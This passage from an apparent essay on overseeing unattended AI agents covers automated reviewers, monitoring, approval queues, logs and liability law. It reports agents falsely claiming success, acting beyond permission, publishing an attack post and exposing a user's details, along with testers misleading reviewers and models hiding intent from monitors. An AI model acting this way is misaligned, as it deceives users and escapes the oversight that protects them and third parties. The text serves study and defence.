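Improving the reviewer outside its blind spot helps only a little. Even if it caught every other error, 3 wrong actions would get through each month. Adding a second reviewer with the same blind spot would leave 3.1 wrong actions a month and almost double the number of good actions blocked. Shrinking the blind spot from half of the errors to a quarter would help more, leaving 2.4.

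If the same model serves as both agent and reviewer, the reviewer is more likely to miss the agent's mistakes, because a model that misreads a phrase when writing a reply may well misread it again when checking one. But using a different model won't help if both models lack the same necessary fact. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions that Yang and colleagues recorded, neither the user's request nor the agent's tool results contained the rule that the action broke. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say whose. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the reviewer approved.

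Qwen Code used one model as both agent and reviewer, and the reviewer missed 25 of 35 actions. Codex used two different OpenAI models, and its reviewer missed 77 of 84. This doesn't show that using one model is better, because each reviewer judged a different set of actions. When Yang and colleagues sent the recorded actions to stronger models from the same companies, the misses rose to 26 for Qwen Code and 82 for Codex.

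Stating the limits clearly worked much better. For the file task, the agent was allowed to delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a named user and a named project. With such limits stated, the miss rate on the same actions fell from 67% to 8% for Claude Code, from 80% to 20% for Qwen Code and from 92% to between 20% and 26% for Codex. False blocks fell to 2% or 3%. When the agents repeated all the tasks with these limits, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs, so the lack of stated limits had caused errors by the agents as well as the reviewers.

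These results are close to the best case because the researchers wrote the statements from the answer key. Real users will forget some limits, but users of an always-on assistant can write their statements once and use them for months. A reviewer can check actions much more easily against "You may move appointments with my dentist and my hairdresser, on weekdays, if nothing else is in the calendar" than against "look after my calendar".

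The reviewer also needs the facts that a rule applies to. A command to cancel a computing job may contain only the job's number, not its owner. In a further test, Yang and colleagues ran nine models through a common reviewing procedure. With the rules stated, the models missed 60% of the wrong cancellations when they could not read the tool results, and 4% when they could. This conflicts with Anthropic's reason for hiding those results. For email, a compromise would be to have ordinary software look up the calendar entry and the recipient's address and give the reviewer those but no email text.

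A reviewer may rate an action as poorly authorised and still approve it. When the limits were stated, Codex's reviewer rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually noting that the effects were small or reversible. If a user wants a limit to hold regardless of the stakes, it should be set as a permission.

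A fresh copy of the same model can still catch some of the agent's mistakes because its job is narrower. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent trained to finish tasks tends to treat an approval step as one more obstacle, while a reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. A developer can find out how much the two copies share the same weaknesses by testing the reviewer on the agent's own past mistakes instead of invented ones. Auto mode missed 17% of real cases but 5.7% of artificial ones, which suggests that invented tests can be too easy, although the two sets also contained different kinds of action.

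### Harm that builds up over many actions

A reviewer that judges one action at a time can approve every step of something the user would not have approved as a whole. Suppose the assistant answers three emails in a week from someone arranging a delivery. It first says that the user is away until the 14th, then gives the street address, then mentions that a neighbour has a key. Each reply answers a reasonable question, but after all three, a stranger knows where the house is, when it will be empty and who can open it.

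This can also happen without an attacker. The assistant might postpone the same client's meeting four times in a month, each time for a good reason, and the client might go elsewhere.

According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company's earlier evaluations missed unwanted behaviour in a long-running model, so it paused access to the model and began monitoring its whole sequence of actions. This kind of monitor reads the record of the agent's actions so far and compares them with what the user wanted. If something looks wrong, it can pause the agent and alert the user, who decides whether to let the work continue.

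Auto mode does something similar when Claude gives part of a task to another agent. Inside that agent's session, the assignment looks like a request from the user, so the reviewer checks it before the work starts. Afterwards, the reviewer reads the agent's full history of actions and adds a warning to the results if it finds a problem.

An always-on agent is harder to monitor because its work spans many sessions. The three replies about the delivery might come from three runs on different days, and a monitor that started afresh with each run would find nothing odd in any of them. The monitor needs its own record that the agent can't change, ideally one that groups actions by the person or account they affect.

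Reading that record takes time and money. If the monitor reread the month's record so far after each of the assistant's 600 actions, it would read about 180,000 entries over the month. Reading it once each evening would reduce that to 9,300, but the monitor could then discover the problem up to a day late, after the assistant had sent the replies. So the user still needs a check before each action that nobody can undo.

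OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a way to limit the expense of monitoring inside the company. The first layer consists of probes, which measure activity inside the model. A reviewing model, an investigating agent and further automated investigation follow, and people respond to what they find. If each layer examines only what the previous one flagged, later layers can't catch what an earlier one missed, which is also the weakness of a triage pipeline.

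A monitor can also step in only after the agent has done harm. In a set of hard tests, Trębacz and colleagues counted auto-review as successful if it would have rejected at least one of the agent's actions, and it succeeded in 96.1% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how much harm the agent could have done before the first rejection.

### Does a reviewer solve the trust problem or move it?

The best argument for automated review is that it is always available and doesn't become less reliable over a long session. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one ordinary approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode, the automated reviewer, blocked 89%. Testers who had already answered at least 50 requests blocked only about 5%, but auto mode did equally well regardless of session length.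 The gap may be smaller in real work, because the testers' own files weren't at risk. But when an agent runs unattended, there is usually no one to check its commands if an automated reviewer doesn't.

The objection is that the user now has to trust a second model, which also works while nobody is watching. Trębacz and colleagues found that testers sometimes misled auto-review into approving commands. They warn that auto-review does not guarantee security and offers little protection against a model that hides its intentions, which can make a harmful request look innocent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking and monitoring alongside training and sandboxes, and does not rely on any one of them alone.

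A second model cannot settle whether the first deserves trust, but the user doesn't have to trust the two equally. A reviewer that can only approve or block actions cannot send an email or spend money itself. At worst, it approves everything the agent's permissions allow, or blocks everything and stops the work. If those permissions are tight, the user loses little by adding a poor reviewer, as long as they don't loosen the permissions because of it.

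Having a reviewer can tempt a user to give the assistant more work. Suppose the user doubles the workload after adding the reviewer with the shared blind spot, which stops 40% of wrong actions. The assistant would then attempt 12 wrong actions a month and 7.2 would get through, more than the 6 that would have happened with the original workload and no reviewer. Once the workload has grown by more than two-thirds, more wrong actions get through than before. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. An increase of that size would let through 4.5 wrong actions a month, still fewer than 6.

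Whether a reviewer is worth having also depends on how much harm a wrong action would do. The hypothetical reviewer blocks 12 good actions to stop 4.8 wrong ones, so it prevents more harm than it causes only if a wrong action is more than 2.5 times as harmful as a wrongful block. With the shared blind spot, the threshold rises to about 5 times. A misfiled receipt may not be that harmful, but a message to the wrong client easily is.

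Payments need a much better reviewer. Under the costs used earlier, the assistant should pay a bill without asking only if the chance of a mistake is below 1 in 10,000. If it gets 1% of payments wrong, the reviewer would have to catch about 99% of those mistakes. Auto mode caught 83% of Claude's real mistakes, in a field where its developers had far more data than anyone has published for payments. The assistant therefore still has to ask the user before paying the electricity bill.

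## What can a person still oversee, and when?

An assistant that must ask its user before paying the electricity bill may need to ask while the user is asleep. A person can oversee an action beforehand, by writing a standing rule or approving a request; while it is happening, by interrupting it; or afterwards, by reading a log and reversing what went wrong. The user's absence affects each kind of oversight differently.

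Standing rules lose the least effectiveness when the user is away, because the user writes them in advance. In TechRadar's *I closed my inbox and waited to see how the afternoon went*, a reporter let ChatGPT watch his email but allowed it to interrupt him only when a message created a real obligation. A rule like this works as well at night as during the day, except that nobody is there to decide cases it doesn't cover.

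Between sessions, users can still approve an agent's actions, but approval takes hours instead of seconds. They mostly can't interrupt the agent. OpenAI advises users of ChatGPT agent to stop a task immediately if something seems suspicious, which only someone who is watching can do. The same page warns against vague requests such as "Check my email and handle everything", which is close to a full description of what an always-on assistant does. Users can still review the agent's actions afterwards, but they do so later, when some actions can't be undone.

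### What an approval request should contain

An approval queue is a list of proposed actions that wait for a person's decision. The user often sees a request on a phone, hours after the event that prompted it and without the transcript. The request therefore has to show the exact action, such as the recipient and full text of an email, along with the event and the instruction the agent is relying on. It should also state whether the user can undo the action, when the answer is due and what will happen if the user doesn't answer.

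Ordinary software should copy the recipient, amount and text from the tool call. If the model has misread the dentist's email, its description of the action will contain the same mistake.

OpenAI's approval cards in ChatGPT describe the app and the proposed action. Depending on the action, the user may be able to deny it, allow it once, allow future low-risk actions on the same account or, for some personal accounts, always allow such actions. A user working through a queue of requests could choose one of the last two options and grant lasting permission while meaning only to confirm one appointment. It would be safer to put those options on a separate screen.

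People seem to check more carefully when they have something concrete to compare. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Developers who inspected diffs, which show the old and new versions of a file side by side, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without looking closely. This may be because careful people both inspect diffs and scrutinize risky requests. Still, an email assistant could easily offer a similar comparison, for example by showing Thursday's calendar before and after a proposed change.

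Grouping requests may also help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. Part of the gap must exist because most single commands are harmless, while people have preferences about plans. Still, a user may give one plan for the morning's work more thought than ten separate prompts. A user can miss a bad item in a group, so any action they can't undo should have its own request.

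### How long a request can wait

Suppose the user checks the queue at nine in the morning and six in the evening, and requests arrive evenly around the clock. The average request waits about 6.4 hours. If the dentist's office holds a slot for four hours, only a third of such requests get an answer in time. A third check at one in the afternoon raises that to half, but the average wait falls only to 5.5 hours because the long overnight gap remains.

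The deadline therefore has to come from the event. The software should sort requests by urgency rather than age, and withdraw a request once the slot is gone.

According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a task that needs approval pauses until the user reviews it. OpenAI advises users to check for a pending approval if a task stops responding, since a waiting task can look broken. If a single task handled all of the hypothetical assistant's events, an approval request left unanswered from Friday evening to Monday morning would delay more than 500 of them. A better design would pause only the action that needs approval and continue with unrelated work.

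### What should happen if nobody answers?

The software can fail closed, act once a deadline has passed, or pass the request to someone else. The right choice depends on the losses introduced earlier. Once the deadline arrives, the software can no longer ask, so it must either ignore the event, with an expected loss of *p*M, or act, with an expected loss of (1 − *p*)W. Acting is better when *p* is above W/(M + W).

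The assistant should fail closed on the electricity bill, leaving it unpaid and continuing to remind the user. If a missed payment costs 20 and a wrong one costs 10,000, it should pay without the user's answer only if the payment is more than 99.8% likely to be correct. The assistant gets 1% of its actions wrong, so it is not reliable enough to do that.

Letting an agent act when the user hasn't replied by a deadline suits a plumber's offer that lapses at noon, if the user can cancel the booking free of charge until the day before the appointment. If a wrong booking counts as a harm of 5 and a missed one as a harm of 20, the agent should accept the offer when the probability that the user wants the appointment is above 20%. However, an attacker who knows that the agent treats silence as consent can exploit this by writing at night and setting a short deadline. The rule should therefore cover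 only kinds of action that the user has listed in advance, and a stranger's email should never be able to set the deadline by itself.

Some requests can't wait, and the agent can't deal with them alone. Suppose a neighbour writes at two in the morning that water is coming through the ceiling. The agent should phone the user and, after ten minutes without an answer, contact a relative who has a key. The user has to choose this person beforehand and decide what they may approve, or the agent may ask someone with no authority, as Ash did. The relative should see only the request, not the user's inbox. If they don't answer either, the agent needs a fallback, which will usually be to fail closed, meaning it doesn't take the action.

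### Why people stop reading the requests

An approval protects the user only if someone reads the request. Researchers studied this problem in aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms long before AI agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers automate a job because a machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. When almost nothing happens on a display, even a motivated person can't keep watching it for more than about half an hour. Operators also lose skills they rarely use, and those are the skills they need when the automation fails. Someone who hasn't handled their own inbox for months may no longer remember which client expects a same-day reply.

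*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments that followed. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, and it appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Automation bias means following a system's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the system gave no warning. The review found both in experts and novices, and neither practice nor instructions reliably removed them.

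A related problem is alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each alert when most alerts need no action. Reducing false alarms helps with fatigue, but it may make complacency worse. Suppose 4 of the assistant's 20 daily actions need approval and 1% of those are wrong. A wrong request then arrives about once every 25 days. A user who approves everything unread will be right 99% of the time and will rarely have a reason to stop.

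The evidence from AI agents fits this research. Anthropic's paid testers became less likely to catch a dangerous command as a session went on, which looks like fatigue. But even early in a session they caught only about 17% of these commands, so fatigue can't fully explain the misses.

Many users also reduce the number of permission requests they get. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had allowed programs such as Python that can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

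In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely to do this as everyone else (61% against 67%, a difference that could easily be chance). Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to look less closely at requests.

Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests. The developers reported their own habits, and the sample doesn't represent the profession.

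Willison agrees that constant requests for approval don't lead to safe behaviour, but he points out that Anthropic's automated reviewer also missed some of the dangerous commands. One compromise is to have an automated reviewer settle some of the requests and leave the rest to people. Cursor, which makes a coding tool with such a reviewer, reports that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. Only about 7% of chats are interrupted even once, because the agent can often find another way to proceed. With fewer requests, users can give each one more attention, but they are never asked about actions the reviewer wrongly approves.

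### What changes as users gain experience

People who stop approving each action may still supervise in other ways. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. This rose to more than 40% among users with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch from when Claude starts working to when it stops.

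Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to monitoring them, but The Decoder described the rise in interruptions as slight. Even experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and the figures don't show whether they stepped in at the right moments.

Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, but 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Users who have switched off approvals can no longer reject a request, so they can only stop an action by interrupting. People who disliked the tool had probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

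Anthropic also found that Claude stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. *SWE-chat* (2026), an outside study of real coding sessions, found that Claude Code stopped to ask much less often than Anthropic had reported. Users in these sessions mostly corrected the agent after it had responded. They interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of the time but objected to its response after about 46% of prompts.

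All of these findings come from interactive use of a coding agent. A later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people also covers only interactive use. A user's skill at interrupting makes no difference when nobody is present. A phone alert wouldn't help much, because the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, so the work would usually be over before the user could respond. To interrupt remotely, the user needs the software to hold an action before it takes effect.

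Anthropic's study contains a little evidence about unattended work. Claude scored almost a million tool calls for autonomy and risk, each from 1 to 10, using data from the company's developer interface. Heartbeat checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Monitoring email and alerting people to urgent messages averaged 7.5 and 1.7. This suggests that some developers were already leaving agents alone in early 2026, at least to watch and report. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. The share would be much higher for an email assistant, because about half of the tool calls came from software engineering and Anthropic counts sending an email to a customer as irreversible.

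### What a log should record

Users can oversee most unattended work mainly after the agent has done it. A useful log records five things about each action. The entry for the dentist's appointment might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Email from the dentist's office, 7:02 |
| Sources read | That email, Thursday's calendar, one stored note |
| Action | Moved the appointment from two to three; sent a reply (full text and address attached) |
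| Authority | Standing rule: "You may move appointments with my dentist" |
| Result | Calendar saved the change; mail server accepted the reply |

The sources recorded in the log help the user trace a prompt injection or a false note to its origin. The recorded authority helps with systematic errors, because a user who finds one invoice sent to the departed accountant can search for every action taken under the same rule and find all 70. The log should also list the events that the agent ignored, since a missed wedding invitation would otherwise leave no trace.

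Software outside the model should write the log, and the agent should not be able to edit it. The results in the log should come from the calendar or mail server, because an agent can report success when a task has failed, as Ash did. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said they often saw agents claim to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

An agent's summary is weak evidence that it acted correctly, even when the summary isn't deceptive. If the agent read "next Friday" as this Friday, the summary will report the appointment as correctly booked. The summary will also leave out an email if the agent failed to recognize that it was important. A summary is still a convenient way to navigate the log if each line links to the entry behind it, so the user can check any line that looks odd.

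Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions, while 63% required approval or a warning before risky ones. People can also keep a log without paying attention to it. Bainbridge noted that factories used to make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An unread log still helps with repairs once someone discovers a problem, but it doesn't help anyone discover the problem sooner.

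### Which actions to review

A user who delegates 600 actions a month won't read 600 log entries. Suppose they review 60 chosen at random, and 6 of the 600 are wrong. Each wrong action has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all six are left out is about 0.9^6, or 53%. That gives the user about a 47% chance of reviewing at least one wrong action. To raise that chance to 95%, they would have to review about 235 actions.

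These figures assume that the user recognises every mistake in the sample. If they recognise only half, their chance of finding any mistakes falls to just over a quarter.

Reviewing riskier actions more often makes much better use of the same effort. Suppose 100 of the actions are messages to other people, 4 of them wrong, and 500 are filed receipts, 2 of them wrong. The user could spend 50 of the 60 reviews on messages and 10 on receipts, choosing at random within each group.

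| How the user picks 60 actions | Chance of including a wrong message | Chance of including a misfiled receipt | Wrong actions included, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 600 | 34% | 19% | 0.6 |
| 50 messages and 10 receipts | 94% | 4% | 2.0 |

Risk-based sampling makes the user less likely to find a misfiled receipt, which is worthwhile if a wrong message does more harm. But this choice relies on a guess about where the errors are. If all six errors were misfiled receipts, the risk-based sample would have an 11% chance of including at least one, compared with 47% for the random sample. The user should therefore keep some reviews for actions that look safe. Software, rather than the agent, should sort the actions by type, because an agent that misjudges a message may also misjudge its risk.

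The timing of the reviews also matters. If the user reads all 60 at the end of the month, the average mistake will be about 15 days old. Two reviews a day take the same total effort, find sampled mistakes within a day, and spare the user a long session in which their attention would fade.

### Do quiet hours keep an agent quiet?

Users can also try to control when an agent contacts them, for example by setting quiet hours or telling it to stop suggesting something. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) read the code and prompts of twelve open-source projects, covering assistants and AI companions, which people use as friends or partners. They found that similar-looking limits used very different mechanisms.

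| Project | Limit | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient (assistant) | Holds notifications during quiet hours | Code |
| N.E.K.O (companion) | Makes no contact after the user says goodbye | Code |
| Leon (assistant) | Waits longer after the user declines a suggestion | Code, once a model has judged that the reply was a refusal |
| GAIA (assistant) | Does not repeat declined offers | An instruction to the model |
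| dylan-heartbeat (companion add-on) | Stays silent when there is no reason to write | The model writing an exact "no action" marker |

A user who sees only the conversation can't tell these apart. An unwanted message from GAIA means the model ignored its instructions. An unwanted message from dylan-heartbeat may mean the software worked as its developer intended, because it normally sends anything other than the marker to the user's phone. Leon's limit holds only if the model correctly interprets a reply such as "maybe later".

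A setting can also cover less than its name suggests. Sentient's quiet hours delay notifications, but its memory maintenance runs when the user is idle, so the agent may be working while the phone is silent. Quiet hours can also lengthen the detection delay if the software holds a warning about a mistake until morning. The user needs an exception for urgent alerts, and code should determine which alerts qualify.

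Deleting a memory can be similarly misleading, because the system may keep the information. Leon marks a record as deleted but erases it only after a retention period, and GAIA keeps outdated facts alongside current ones. Feng and colleagues inspected the projects without running them, so they can describe how the developers built these limits but not how often the limits fail.

They also interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions. One relied on an informal agreement that her companion would consult her. After it revealed her occupation in a forum post, it generally did consult her, but the interviews did not establish whether any software enforced this. Another restricted her agent to read-only access after it changed files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection. The women all came from one social media platform, and most were in romantic relationships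 with their agents, so they can't represent users of email assistants. But they are probably not the only users who set a firm limit only after something has gone wrong.

Feng and colleagues argue that users can leave some of what an agent writes unread, such as its diary, but should always be able to inspect and correct what it records about them and what it does to other people. That includes emails to pen pals, though one participant had set up an email account so that her companion could write these without her reading them.

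## Who answers for what an unattended agent does?

People who receive an email from an agent may act on it before the agent's user knows about it. Suppose the assistant's user runs a bakery. At eleven on Monday night, the bakery's box supplier emails new terms that raise prices by 12% and require the bakery to buy at least 500 boxes a month for a year. The assistant accepts from the bakery's email address. The supplier delivers the first 500 boxes on Thursday, and the user finds out the following Monday.

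### Does the agreement bind the bakery?

In the United States, an order placed by an unattended agent probably binds its user, unless the supplier had reason to know that something was wrong. The main source is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted and nearly all states have adopted. It defines an electronic agent as a program that starts actions or responds to electronic records without a person reviewing them. Such a program can form a contract with a person or another program, even if its user never saw the terms. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Automated Transactions* and the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* contain this rule in almost identical words.

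The model law's official comments treat the program as its user's tool. A contract normally requires intention, which here comes from the person's decision to program and use the machine, as when a computer is set up to order goods when it receives certain information about stock. The bakery's assistant is a harder case because nobody programmed it to commit the business for a year. The drafters foresaw that artificial intelligence might let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and wrote that courts could interpret the definition accordingly. A court might treat today's agents differently, but a user would be unwise to count on it.

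The Act applies only if both sides have agreed to deal electronically. A court can infer that agreement from years of orders by email. Under the Act, ordinary contract law still determines whether the assistant's reply was a valid acceptance and what the terms are.

The bakery can't avoid responsibility by saying that nobody read the supplier's email. Under the Act, a message normally counts as received once it reaches the system the recipient uses for such messages, even if no one is aware of it. Siegler (2026), in *Blame My AI Agent*, jokes that "I'm sorry, my AI agent didn't flag this for me" is the new excuse for an unanswered email, but it may not help the bakery. If the bakery's contract lets the supplier raise prices with 30 days' notice, the notice period could start even if the assistant has filed the email with the newsletters.

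### What if the agent made a mistake?

The Act lets individuals undo the effect of an error they make while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must also report the error promptly, return or destroy what they received as instructed, and not have benefited from it.

This rule doesn't help the bakery, because its own agent made the mistake. But if a self-employed box maker types $15 instead of $150 and the assistant accepts at once, the rule may let the box maker withdraw. The assistant could protect the bakery by repeating the price and asking the box maker to confirm it before accepting.

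The Act leaves an agent's own errors to the parties' contract and the general law of mistake. Broadly, US contract law lets a party cancel a contract over a serious mistake if it did not bear the risk of the mistake and the other party caused it or had reason to know of it. The bakery's case therefore depends largely on what the supplier could reasonably assume.

A reply within a minute at eleven at night suggests that a program wrote it, but the supplier would have little reason to suspect a mistake, because businesses often accept price rises of 12%. The supplier would have more reason to suspect one if the minimum order were ten times what the bakery usually buys, or if the owner had always negotiated prices by phone. If the supplier had hidden an instruction to AI assistants in its email, its case for enforcing the agreement would be weak, because it would have caused the mistake itself.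 Even then, the supplier could argue that the bakery took the risk by letting an agent answer its suppliers unsupervised.

The bakery can improve its position by agreeing with the supplier in advance on a security procedure, which under the Act can include calling back to check. Suppose they agree to confirm unusual orders by phone, and the supplier doesn't call. If the bakery did its part and the call would have revealed the error, the bakery can avoid the effect of the mistaken message. Under the official comments, this rule covers machine errors as well as human ones.

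Delay becomes harder to excuse once the user discovers the acceptance, so the user should object that Monday and ask what to do with the boxes. If the bakery keeps using them and pays the new price without complaint, a court may conclude that the bakery has approved the agreement.

### Can the user recover the loss from the developer?

The supplier may be able to hold the bakery to the deal even if a software fault caused it. The bakery may not be able to recover its loss from the assistant's developer, because subscription terms often limit what a software company owes its customers. US product liability law mainly covers injuries and property damage, and courts often refuse to apply it to purely financial losses, such as those from a bad contract for boxes.

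The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would apply product liability to AI systems. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, people could sue developers over defective design or failure to warn. But the bill's text defines a "deployer" to include anyone who uses an AI system for their own personal or commercial purposes, which would include the bakery's owner.

The European Union's revised product liability directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, expressly covers software. It lets people claim for certain kinds of damage to property and personal data without proving that the manufacturer was careless. If a defect caused an agent to destroy someone's family photos, the directive could apply. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the bakery's.

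### Does EU law require a human overseer?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They need to remain aware of automation bias, and they must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and stop the system.

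The amount of oversight the article requires depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it, and a person does not have to approve every action. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) sets a deadline of 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products as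 a safety component.

Article 14 does not cover an ordinary personal assistant. A stand-alone system counts as high-risk because of its purpose, and the examples in Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) include recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Sorting email and moving a dentist appointment are not on the list, so Article 14 would not cover the bakery's assistant even after December 2027. The Act also exempts individuals from a deployer's duties when they use AI for purely personal purposes. The definition in the AI LEAD Act has no such exemption.

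The same assistant could become high-risk if the bakery used it to rank job applicants. The bakery could also take on a provider's legal duties by giving a general-purpose assistant this new purpose. If the assistant sent rejections overnight, a person reading the log in the morning could not reverse them before the applicants found out. Holding the rejections until someone had reviewed them would fit Article 14 much better.

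Official guidance for agents is broader but voluntary. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's powers before using it, decide when a person must approve its actions, and tell users what it can do. In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced an initiative to develop standards for agents, including ways to identify them and verify what they may do. A court could consider such guidance when deciding whether a business took reasonable care, though the guidance would not decide the bakery's dispute.

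### What would the SAFE AI Act change?

Two Democrats and one Republican in the US House of Representatives have proposed the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act (SAFE AI Act), which has not become law. They released an outline on 19 November 2026, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). On 2 December, Targeted News Service carried their announcement of a full discussion draft.

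*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill that would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block models that seem unacceptably dangerous. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if that happened on 1 January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028.

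A rule about third parties would probably do little for the bakery, because the bakery is the agent's user. It might help someone like Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, who had no connection to the agent that attacked him in a post. But the rule could be hard to apply in his case, because the agent's operator switched between models from several companies and Shambaugh might have to find out which one wrote the post. He would also need to show that the attack was unintended, and the only evidence about what the operator wanted comes from the operator.

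Other proposals divide responsibility differently. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would remove some of the obstacles outsiders face when suing an AI developer (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties want users as well as makers of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for their misuse. The Trump administration has also embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects this to lead to conflicts over who pays.

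### Should the user or the developer pay?

The argument for holding users responsible is that they decide what the agent is for, which accounts it can reach and when it must ask, and they benefit from its work. The bakery's owner could have written "never accept new terms" in a minute, while the developer could not have known how many boxes a bakery needs. If users could disown their agents' agreements, they could keep the good deals and cancel the bad ones. Suppliers would then have to confirm every message with a person, so the agent would save little time for anyone.

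This argument is convincing for ordinary deals, but users often have less control than their settings suggest. Yue told her agent to ask first, but the software apparently dropped the instruction when it compressed the transcript, a fault that users can't reasonably be expected to find. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown, and a developer who knows this can't fairly treat every click on "approve" as an informed decision.

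The argument for developer liability is strongest when the agent harms someone who never subscribed to it. Shambaugh had not agreed to any terms of service, and neither had the Philadelphia police. They could not change the agent's permissions, read its log or switch it off. A warning to the user doesn't protect these people, and a contract between the user and the developer can't take away their right to compensation.

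Developers can also prevent some harm that individual users have little reason to worry about. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 100,000 users has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an agent error that costs an outsider $2,000. The expected harm is only $2 per user per year, so few users will spend an evening changing settings to avoid it, but the total across all users is $200,000 a year. If the developer could prevent these errors for $50,000, it should, but it has less reason to do so if others pay for the harm.

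Developers should not have to pay for all the harm agents cause, because some users will tell their agents to harass people or give them reckless instructions. A volunteer who maintains free agent software may also be unable to pay or to control how people use it. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, offers a compromise in a model bill on product liability. Developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly and severally liable, so an injured person could collect the full amount from any one of them. Each party's final share would depend on how much it contributed to the harm.

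Suppose an agent's false post costs a freelancer $10,000 in lost work, and a court finds the model's developer 70% responsible and the agent's operator 30%. The freelancer could collect all $10,000 from the developer, which could then try to recover $3,000 from the operator. If the operator is anonymous, as in Shambaugh's case, the developer loses that $3,000 instead of the freelancer.

The bill treats the model's developer as its manufacturer unless someone else alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. It would be hard to argue that an OpenClaw agent's changes to its personality file were unforeseeable, since the default file invites them. However, a court might not count them as changes to the model at all. The bill would also void any contract between businesses that shifts the developer's liability to someone else. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute would bar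 liability waivers and make developers liable for catastrophic harm even if they took reasonable care.

Joint liability is reasonable for people who have no relationship with the user. It is less suitable for the bakery's agreement, because the supplier chose to do business with the bakery and can ask it to confirm unusual terms. The bakery should normally honour the agreement and have a claim against the developer if a defect caused it. US law already takes roughly this approach to honouring agreements, but it gives users little help with claims against developers.

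### Why records and disclosure matter

Dividing responsibility fairly requires knowing what went wrong. The bakery's owner may have told the assistant to keep deliveries going at any price, the model may have mistaken a new contract for a routine order, or the software may have lost a rule the owner wrote. The assistant's email to the supplier looks the same in each case, so finding the cause requires the log and the standing instructions in force that night.

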